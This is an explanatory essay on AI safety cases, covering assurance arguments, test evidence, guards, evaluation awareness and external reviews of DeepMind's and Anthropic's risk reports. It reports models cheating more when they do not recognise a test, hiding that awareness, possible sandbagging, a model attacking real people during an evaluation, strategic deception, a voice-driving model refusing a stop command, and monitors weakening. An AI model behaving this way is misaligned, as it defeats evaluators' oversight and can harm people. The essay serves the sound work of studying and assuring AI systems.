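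A fairly small experiment could separate the effect of asking for counterexamples from the effect of the argument's form. Researchers would plant the same faults in several copies of a modest system, including some that only the people playing its operators knew about. One group of teams would write ordinary positive arguments. A second would do the same but have to ask the operators for a counterexample to each claim. A third would use eliminative argumentation, with the same access to the operators and the same number of hours. If the second group found as many faults as the third, companies could keep their existing notation and change only the questions they ask. If the third group found more, the form would be helping teams find faults beyond those they find by asking for counterexamples.

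## What machine learning does to evidence and assumptions

At BlackBerry QNX, programmers could describe lapses in the process because they had done the work themselves. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a trained model. To make the goods-yard detector, the team ran a program that gradually adjusted millions of numbers until the detector made few mistakes on labelled photographs. People chose the photographs and the general design, but the program set the numbers, and people cannot say what any one of them is for.

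Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that, for a learned component, developers cannot reach the near-complete understanding that Assurance 2.0 requires. Such a component usually has no specification precise enough to check it against, and people cannot read whatever model of the world it may contain. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on tests, which are not enough for a critical system.

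### Nothing in the program to point to

Suppose the goods-yard vehicle must sound a horn whenever it reverses. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do this, and a reviewer can find, read and test them. The vehicle must also detect people who are crouching, but no particular lines of code do that. Nobody can write down in pixels what a crouching person looks like, so the training photographs take the place of a specification. A reviewer who compares the requirements with the code will notice if the programmer forgot the horn, but a detector trained without photographs of crouching people looks just as complete as one trained with them.

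A positive argument normally follows the design, with a claim about each component and a reason why the components together are enough. The team can divide the claim about the detector only by operating conditions, such as daylight, rain and darkness. Each branch then ends in a test score, with no explanation of why the detector should work. Conditions can also combine, as when someone crouches in the rain at dusk, which makes it hard to support the sideclaim that the list covers everything.

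Eliminative argumentation has a similar difficulty. In Goodenough and colleagues' program with four blocks, an engineer could see which block was still untested. But every photograph passes through the whole detector, so there is no untested block. Success on one photograph may be weak evidence of success on another that looks almost the same to a person. Engineers can still list doubts about the photographs, the labels and the yard, but the structure of the program no longer helps them do so.

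### What 3,000 perfect results leave open

Suppose the team retrains the detector and tests it on 3,000 new photographs, and it finds the pedestrian in every one. It could still have a small miss rate and have been lucky. To find how large that rate could plausibly be, the team looks for the value of p at which 3,000 successes in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

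The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1 per cent. The top claim allows 1 per cent, so the detector seems to have a tenfold margin.

The calculation applies only to scenes like those in the photographs. Suppose that in 2 per cent of real encounters the pedestrian is crouching to strap down a pallet, that no test photograph shows this, and that the detector misses 30 per cent of crouching people. If it misses 0.1 per cent of everyone else, its true miss rate is:

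(0.98 × 0.1%) + (0.02 × 30%) ≈ 0.7%

This is seven times the upper bound. The top claim is still true, but it would be false if people crouched in slightly more than 3 per cent of encounters.

The test results do not reveal this, because the detector would have scored 3,000 out of 3,000 whether people in the yard crouched all day or never did. The score is equally probable either way, so by Good's measure it has no weight as evidence of how often they crouch. More tests of the same kind would barely help. After 30,000 perfect results the upper bound would fall to 0.01 per cent, but with the same crouching workers the true rate would still be about 0.6 per cent.

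A fair sample of real encounters would have exposed the problem. Out of 3,000, about 60 would involve someone crouching, and the detector would miss about 18 of them. The chance of it detecting everyone in the sample would be about one in 1.3 billion. Engineers call the mix of situations that a system meets in use its operational profile, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that statistical testing depends on getting this profile right. That is difficult before the vehicle starts work, and the profile may change once it does, for example if people get used to the driverless vehicle and stop getting out of its way.

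The goods-yard argument already includes the assumption that the test images resemble the yard, so either form of argument has a place to record the doubt. But someone first has to think of crouching, and the person most likely to do so is a worker who straps down pallets and may never have heard of a safety case.

### A crack detector that matches the experts

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind of gap. Engineers at DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, want to know whether a program that finds cracks in photographs is as good as an expert who inspects the surface up close. The evidence is that the program found cracks in a set of test images about as well as experts who looked at the same images.

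A defeater for the step from the images to the real inspection is that experts may find more cracks in person than in photographs, because on site they can change the viewing angle or shine a torch along the surface. If so, the program has matched the experts only on a task where they perform worse than they would on site. Hafver and colleagues do not know whether experts find more cracks in person, so they mark the defeater "uncertain", which makes the top claim uncertain too.

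Their three values are true, false and uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which means that it passes four checks:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and someone has actively looked for evidence against the claim.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and people have looked for hidden assumptions.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
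- The method is an established one that people applied correctly, or independent experts have approved it.

A conclusion takes the value of the argument below it if the justification for that step is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the test results are.

The rule differs from the one in Assurance 2.0 only when the justification is true and the argument below is false. Hafver and colleagues then make the conclusion false, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues leave it unsupported. Making it false is reasonable for the crack detector, because a program that did worse than experts in a fair comparison isn't as good as they are. Other arguments need more care. If either of the goods-yard vehicle's two brakes can stop it, the team has to join the claims about them with "or", because with "and" one faulty brake would make the conclusion false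 even though the vehicle could still stop.

One claim in the example is that the test images are distributed like the images from real inspections. Hafver and colleagues assume, for the purpose of the paper, that the knowledge behind this claim is strong, but in practice it may be the hardest claim to support. They have not yet tried the method on a real case.

When knowledge is weak, they suggest that a team may treat a claim as an assumption if it can enforce the claim, detect when it stops being true and respond, or reasonably require someone else to control it. In their example, they assume that the photographs cover at least as much of the surface as a planned close-up inspection would, because someone can check this. By this standard, "the test images resemble the yard" is too vague to be an assumption. "The vehicle operates only in daylight" would qualify, because a light sensor could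 stop the vehicle at dusk. A rule that nobody may strap down pallets while the vehicle is moving would also qualify if a supervisor enforced it.

### Watching a robot arm in space

When a robotic arm moves on a crewed spacecraft, ground operators watch its telemetry, the measurements it sends back, for signs of failure. They may miss subtle faults, and fixed rules that catch complex ones are hard to write. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether a learned monitor could help. The study is a collaboration between MDA Space, a space robotics company, and Critical Systems Labs, the firm behind the Large Hadron Collider case. The team is writing a safety case because the American and European space standards for safety software do not account for machine learning.

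The monitor would work alongside the existing rules and the human operators, on the principle that adding it should make the whole system safer. One branch of the argument covers the limits on what the monitor can do. The other covers the net reduction in risk, with separate cases for when there is a fault and when there is none. Because the claim is a comparison, the team has to show that the monitor won't make the operators perform worse, but doesn't have to show that it catches everything.

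*AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) makes this doubt explicit with defeaters. One is that operators may ignore alarms if too many are false. Another danger is that they trust the monitor and check less carefully themselves. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias.

Complacency can make a system with a monitor less safe than one without it. Suppose operators working alone notice 90 of every 100 faults, and the monitor notices 80. If their misses are independent, both miss only two faults in 100. If the operators come to rely on the monitor and notice only 40 faults themselves, both miss 12. That is more than the 10 the operators missed when working alone, although the monitor's test score hasn't changed.

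The team uses the argument to guide development instead of writing it afterwards, so such doubts can lead to new tests. Metamorphic testing, for example, starts from a case that the model gets right, changes the input in a known way, and checks that the output is what an engineer would expect. A small shift in timing should not make the model report normal behaviour as a fault. The team has written 15 of these expectations, which serve as a kind of requirement for a component that otherwise has none. In preliminary results, the best models failed 30 of 150 tests on each of five expectations. Under four of the five, normal data should still count as normal after a small change, so each failure on those four was a false alarm of the kind the defeater describes.

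A second technique generates test cases that cover combinations of input values. It produced 3,970 cases when it covered every combination of four values, and the best models passed 96.6 per cent of them on average. They detected 96.7 per cent of the faults but recognised only half of the normal cases as normal. The overall score could be this high only if almost all of the cases contained a fault. Real telemetry presumably has long normal stretches and few faults, so the score is very weak evidence of how often operators would get false alarms.

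These are early results, and the team is still answering some of its defeaters. The defeater about false alarms already helps readers see which of these numbers to look at.

### A language model that takes driving instructions

Talk2Drive is an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by speaking. A speech-recognition program transcribes the command, a large language model interprets it, and the car runs the script that the model selects. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety argument for such a system and tested whether the evidence could support it. They ran the tests on a laptop rather than in a moving car.

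Feakins and colleagues present a positive argument in GSN that focuses on one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes. The first is that the language model takes too long. They treat this under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for harm that a system can cause when it works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The argument requires suitable computing hardware, a fast enough model, and continuous testing and monitoring.

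The second cause is that the model does something other than what people want. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls the remedy value alignment, meaning that the system acts in line with human values and intentions. Its few short sections on the subject suggest measures such as adversarial and robustness tests, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, and reward modelling, in which developers train the model on judgements of its output.

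A carmaker that buys a finished model can't easily follow all of this advice. AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of text for general use, so the carmaker has no control over the training data and little access to the model's workings. It can run its own tests and give the model written instructions, but Feakins and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on such instructions to a fox guarding the henhouse. Further training on driving examples, known as fine-tuning, might correct some errors, but research from 2023 found that even harmless-looking training data can have unintended effects on a model.

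In the experiment, someone spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. The table's last column shows how often each model chose the same script as a simple keyword rule.

| Model | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 21 of 30 |
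| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 for the language model alone | 105.1 | 19 of 30 |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and nearly three kilometres in 105 seconds. For safety, the longest delay matters more than the average, because it may happen while the driver is trying to avoid a collision.

The agreement scores are harder to interpret. When the driver said "Please speed up", the keyword rule selected a change to the left lane, and so did all four models. This counts as agreement, but the driver may not have wanted to change lanes. Feakins and colleagues say that the score measures consistency, not correctness. Nobody has yet connected this measured consistency to a useful claim.

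Readers can learn more from individual failures. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right, the speech recogniser passed an empty transcript to Claude Opus 4.5, which chose to change to the left lane. The recogniser transcribed another command as Welsh, and the system still acted on it.

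Thirty commands cannot show how common such failures are, and Feakins and colleagues do not claim that they can. They are also too few to support a claim of safety. Even if all thirty had succeeded and been a fair sample of real use, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been nearly 10 per cent. But one refusal is enough to disprove a claim that the system always stops when ordered to. The tests are therefore much more useful as a source of defeaters than as support. The results also apply only to the models in the table, all of which now have successors, and a carmaker that changed the model would have to test again.

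Feakins and colleagues marked several goals in the argument as incomplete, including the one for a safety monitor, because it is unclear how such a monitor would work. So a positive argument can show a gap as clearly as a list of defeaters can, if its authors are willing to leave it visible. Feakins and colleagues had no product to release, which probably made it easier to do so.

### Guards around the learned part

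Some of the Talk2Drive failures have simple fixes. A few lines of ordinary code could reject an empty transcript, and a few more could send any command containing "stop" to a conventional routine for stopping safely, without involving the language model.

According to what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, engineers should design a system so that its safety doesn't depend on trusting the learned part, because nobody can understand that part well enough. They surround the learned part with guards, simpler components that check or limit what it does, and make the safety argument about the guards. Where one guard might fail, they add others. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is needed.

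One of their examples is a geofence, a boundary that a vehicle such as a drone must not cross. The software that flies the drone can be of any complexity, because a small separate program compares the drone's position with the boundary and takes over before the drone reaches it. Engineers can specify this program exactly, trace each requirement to its code, and perhaps prove that the code is correct. They can then argue that the drone will stay inside the boundary while knowing very little about the software that flies it.

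A laser scanner could act as a guard in the goods yard too, stopping the vehicle whenever anything solid, such as a crouching worker or a stack of pallets, was within its stopping distance. The top claim would then be about the scanner and the brakes, which engineers know how to assure, rather than about how many pedestrians the detector finds. The vehicle would also stop for empty boxes, so the company would lose time.

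Bloomfield (2025) adds in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* that engineers can make a system's surroundings easier to understand by changing them. Bloomfield's example is a railway, which keeps most people off the track, so a train needs to know much less about its surroundings than a car does. A company that fenced off a vehicle's route would need a guard only at the gates.

Using a guard also assumes that it does not fail at the same time as the part it protects. Suppose the detector misses 7 people in 1,000 and the scanner misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person about 7 times in a million. But if the scanner fails only in thick fog, when the camera can't see anything either, both miss 1 person in 1,000. Each component's test score is the same in both cases, so again someone has to recognise that fog could make both fail.

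### When the guard has to see

A geofence guard needs only the vehicle's position, but a guard for a car in traffic has to know where the other road users are, and it may need machine learning to find out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) raise this difficulty themselves in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They explain that any system which interacts with the world needs an accurate model of it to work out what to do. In a driverless car, a learned perception system builds that model, and from the dependability perspective nobody can give assurance that the model is accurate.

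In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object and back, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver, who was supposed to be the last safeguard, was looking at a phone.

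A simpler guard might have done better, because it would not have had to classify her, only to detect something solid moving into the car's path. But it could not have relied on a rule as crude as the one in the goods yard, because a car that braked for every object near its path could hardly drive in a city, and sudden braking can also cause crashes. To tell a pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag, the guard needs some of the same perception it is meant to check.

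The rival view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that engineers should produce evidence about the learned part itself. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), for example, proposes measuring properties such as a component's accuracy and using the uncertainty in each measurement to express how much confidence it justifies. The paper also accepts that safety is largely meaningful only for a whole system, so a measurement of the component can be only part of the case.

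This evidence is necessary when a guard depends on learned perception, because the argument has no other support at that point. But if the crouching workers are missing from the test data, the measured accuracy will be too high and the uncertainty around it too low.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both perspectives, and place designs along a spectrum between them. Towards the dependability end, engineers can combine different kinds of sensor, or divide the operating conditions into narrow sets that are easier to handle. The argument depends less on test data when the guard has less to perceive. This is a strong reason to buy the scanner for the goods yard, regardless of the detector's score. For a language model that does general office work, it is much harder to say what a simple guard would check.

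### When the model may recognise the test

The goods-yard detector processes a photograph the same way whether it comes from a test or from the yard. Developers can't assume the same of recent language models. Even when a test represents real use very well, a model may behave differently because something suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A safety case that relies on tests of such a model therefore needs one more assumption, that the model behaves in use as it did in testing.

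Evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater for that case. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this awareness undermines the evidence evaluations provide, and expects more capable models to conceal it better.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models before their release. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A developer with such results can no longer assume by default that the model did not know it was being tested, and then look for exceptions.

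A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. They judged that in 43 per cent of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32 per cent. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A reader of a safety case would need this estimate to decide how far to discount the results.

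A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also have a different effect from letting it guess.

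If the figures held more generally, a clean test result would be much weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators run 20 trials and see no cheating. A model that cheats 34 per cent of the time would produce that result by luck about once in 4,000 sets of 20 trials, so the evaluators would have good reason to think the true rate was lower. But if the same model cheats only 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test, it would produce a clean result almost one time in four. The evaluators can't tell from the 20 trials whether the model recognised the test.

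Reviewers can't rely on the model to disclose that it recognises a test. According to IAPS, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of AISI's tests in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72 per cent of the time) but disclosed this more often (in 11 per cent of interactions). A reviewer who searched the transcripts for the word "test" would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

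When a model does something dangerous in a test, developers may also be tempted to use evaluation awareness as an excuse and say the model knew nothing was real. AISI had reason to examine this argument after July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during one of the institute's own security evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

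Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Together with the findings on cheating, this means that if a model may have recognised a test, its good behaviour only weakly supports a safety claim, while bad behaviour still counts heavily against it.

The goods-yard team could check its assumption by watching the vehicle at work, and developers of language models can monitor their models in use. The monitor is often another language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning, so this guard also depends on machine learning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before release, that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),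 the technical report behind this finding, says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A developer who answers the doubt about testing by promising to monitor the model must therefore also defend the assumption that the monitor will still work on the next version.

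## What outside reviewers found in an AI developer's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, Phuong and colleagues argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers later examined the case using Assurance 2.0, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps as a basis for a deployment decision, but they did not conclude that the model was dangerous.

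### DeepMind's argument

It is hard to prove that a model has no harmful goals. DeepMind argued instead that, whatever its goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked two abilities it would need. Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. The central premise is:

the model causes severe harm → (it has top human-level stealth) and (it has basic situational awareness)

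If this is true, a model that lacks either stealth or awareness cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five stealth tasks and eleven awareness tasks, and it generally did poorly.

The reviewers found the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and they praised DeepMind for releasing the tests and being unusually open about possible defeaters. But they objected that the case requires only one of the two abilities to be missing, and recommended showing that the model lacks both. The original logic is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. Showing that the model lacks both would add a safety margin in case that premise is wrong. For example, a model might not need situational awareness if a user had already told it everything relevant.

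### How the review worked

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, about four person-months in total. Between them they knew about system safety, machine learning, AI testing and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

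The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe. After studying the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not influence one another. The team then examined the scope of the case, modelled the system, considered how it could cause harm, listed defeaters, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases.

After the first reading, the reviewers' combined list already included many of the doubts they later developed, and the more experienced members had noticed more of them. The reviewers never pursued a few significant points on the list, including that DeepMind treats each ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model could have part of it. The later steps therefore seem to have helped mainly by explaining and supporting doubts that experienced readers already had. But the reviewers had just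 studied Assurance 2.0, so their list cannot show what they would have noticed without it.

### What the top claim covers

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that a model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not intend. The text is about harm through scheming, but the claim is not limited to scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind meant the broader version, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The case would then also have to cover accidents, such as an employee mistakenly giving the model access to the wrong system, where the model could do damage without any stealth or awareness.

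Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper describes it as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly, and leaves society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a threshold to test the claim, so they chose one, based partly on New York's AI safety law and British government guidance. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

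DeepMind also did not make clear where it meant people to use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. Evidence that is good enough to let a few researchers use the model might be much too weak to let engineers use it when they maintain software on billions of devices.

DeepMind also did not say exactly what "the model" included. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system, with eleven components, including its memory, its tools, its monitoring software and the people who approve its work. They say DeepMind tested only the language model at the centre. This is slightly too strong, because in the awareness tasks the model ran as an agent on a computer and could read and change files. But most of these tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what the model might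 learn about its surroundings if it remembered earlier work.

DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions under which it would expire. The case depends on the model lacking abilities such as planning and situational awareness, which developers are trying to improve because they make models more useful.

### Two software failures

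DeepMind required such a high level of stealth because it also assumed that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It reasoned that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it started using faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In each case, a single harmful change got past ordinary controls without any need for stealth.

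CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both failures were accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about deliberate sabotage. They refute the premise as DeepMind worded it, but they do not show how well ordinary oversight prevents sabotage. DeepMind could limit the premise and the top claim to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence about sabotage, and the reviewers found very little. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support of the premise, but the paper contains only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

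### Twenty defeaters

Two reviewers each looked for defeaters in one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters and marked ten as ones that DeepMind had already noted, such as the possibility that AI systems act too fast for people to oversee them.

The reviewers object that DeepMind neither resolved these ten defeaters nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. Phuong and colleagues had said only that they expected the case to hold in the near future. Under Assurance 2.0, the defeaters still block the top claim, even though the developers pointed them out themselves.

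### What the tests confirmed

The reviewers used the comparison behind Good's measure, but reported their judgements in words.

| Claim | How far the evidence confirms it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderately |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
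| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderately |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

The evidence is better for claims about the tests than for claims about the model in use. In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model has to notice that it cannot finish unless it changes a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tasks because it is bad at using a computer, or because it understands its situation but does not act on it. Only two of the five stealth tasks gave DeepMind's claim much support.

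The reviewers did not use numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. To see how much the overlap matters, suppose an assessor thinks a model that lacks awareness is twice as likely to fail each awareness task as one that has it. If the eleven tasks are independent, failing all of them multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2^11, or 2,048, but if they amount to only three distinct tests, it multiplies the odds by 8.

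Rating the evidence in words did not remove the subjectivity. One appendix describes two of the stealth tasks as weak evidence about stealth, because the results have several other explanations, while another describes the same tasks as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they said its results "were not directly useful".

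### Three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, arguing only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. A counter-case can also make the stronger claim that a system is unsafe.

One counter-case about the tests contains six arguments, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. One is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), a possibility DeepMind mentioned but did not rule out. Another repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's point that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance when failure could cause severe harm. That argument applies equally to every developer who relies on behavioural tests, so it is a criticism of the approach more than of DeepMind's work.

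According to the counter-case about human oversight, DeepMind does not explain who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because an AI system can produce more work than people can read, and many copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

The last counter-case is that DeepMind tested the product but offered no evidence about the organisation behind it. The company could update the model after testing it, or commercial pressure could lead managers to reduce oversight. Aircraft and medical device makers must provide evidence about their processes and staff as well as their products.

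### Research paper or deployment case

The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a public summary of the model, cites the case. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If the case was only a research paper, some of the criticism is unfair, because a research paper need not include a complete record of hazards.

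Google's later documents make the reviewers' choice easier to defend. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the same argument to Google's next model, which solved three of eleven situational awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. The report still called the approach exploratory. But outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google was therefore using the argument to interpret a worrying result about a model it considered ready to release.

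On 17 April 2026 Google made the argument a formal part of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework requires regular risk assessments for any model that reaches a set level of stealth and awareness, and these assessments also cover high-risk uses inside the company. If a model stays below this and all the other levels in the framework, Google considers its risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities to cause serious harm.

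The new assessments can also consider a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Some reviewers had noted that the original case addressed only capability. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* provides an example of evidence about propensities, reporting that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios. Such evidence matters more as the argument from inability gets weaker.

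Google published the new framework ten days before the date on the review, so the framework was not a response to the published review, though DeepMind had been offered a draft. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

### How much weight the review can bear

The review covered one case, and no second team reviewed it, so nobody knows whether other reviewers would also have called the evidence weak. Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, also helped design and write the review, so it is not an independent test of the method. Some of the faults the review lists are departures from the CAE notation that Assurance 2.0 uses, such as attaching evidence to a claim without an explanation in between. But the most important findings do not depend on the method. For example, anyone can check that the paper leaves "severe harm" undefined and that nine of the awareness tasks are much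 alike.

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for four months, and the review appeared eleven months after the case. The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. They recommend that developers identify the weakest parts of a case themselves and describe what evidence would overturn it. They also want safety cases to name the company as the author instead of individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

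### A review with more access

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how the two organisations worked together.

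| | Review of DeepMind's case | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Published documents | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and private answers |
| Contact | A clarification at the start and a chance to comment on a draft | A shared chat channel and more than two dozen queries |
| Time | Three months, part-time | Two weeks to a first draft |
| Developer's control over publication | None reported | A nondisclosure agreement and a veto |
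| Result | The case does not justify deployment | METR agrees with the conclusion but finds significant problems in the reasoning |

Anthropic's private answers resolved three of METR's objections and made another less serious. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections from a second review. One of the dropped objections was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of harmful goals mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, although such goals could also come from other stages of training.

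METR still had two main objections. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from them.

METR also thought that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that they might have felt under pressure. If a company questions only the answers it does not want, its survey can easily confirm what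 it already believes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report, again warns that such surveys are unreliable.

METR found the original survey answers in a document Anthropic had published, so an outsider without special access could have raised the same objection. The passages Anthropic redacted also had little influence on METR's conclusions. Access seems to have helped mainly by letting METR ask questions and letting Anthropic correct its report.

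In return, METR gave up some independence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained. But METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future developers to be able to remove sensitive details from a review but not block it.

DeepMind's reviewers asked whether a document justified its conclusion. METR also asked whether the conclusion was true, partly by using its own tests of Claude models, so its more favourable finding does not show that Anthropic had written a better case. METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model for the first time.

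### What the decision-maker has to understand

Even a good review is of limited use if the decision-maker does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that the decision-maker must understand the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its authors understood the system. They think this evidence is becoming less reliable, because developers are under pressure to work faster and AI can write a coherent document that nobody properly understands.

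Safety engineers call a safety case that merely approves a decision "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see this risk in cases written for finished models. They compare a model to an aircraft engine, which people trust because of careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. On this view, whoever approves an AI model needs to know what dangers the developer considered before and during training and what it changed as a result, information that DeepMind's test scores, for example, do not provide.

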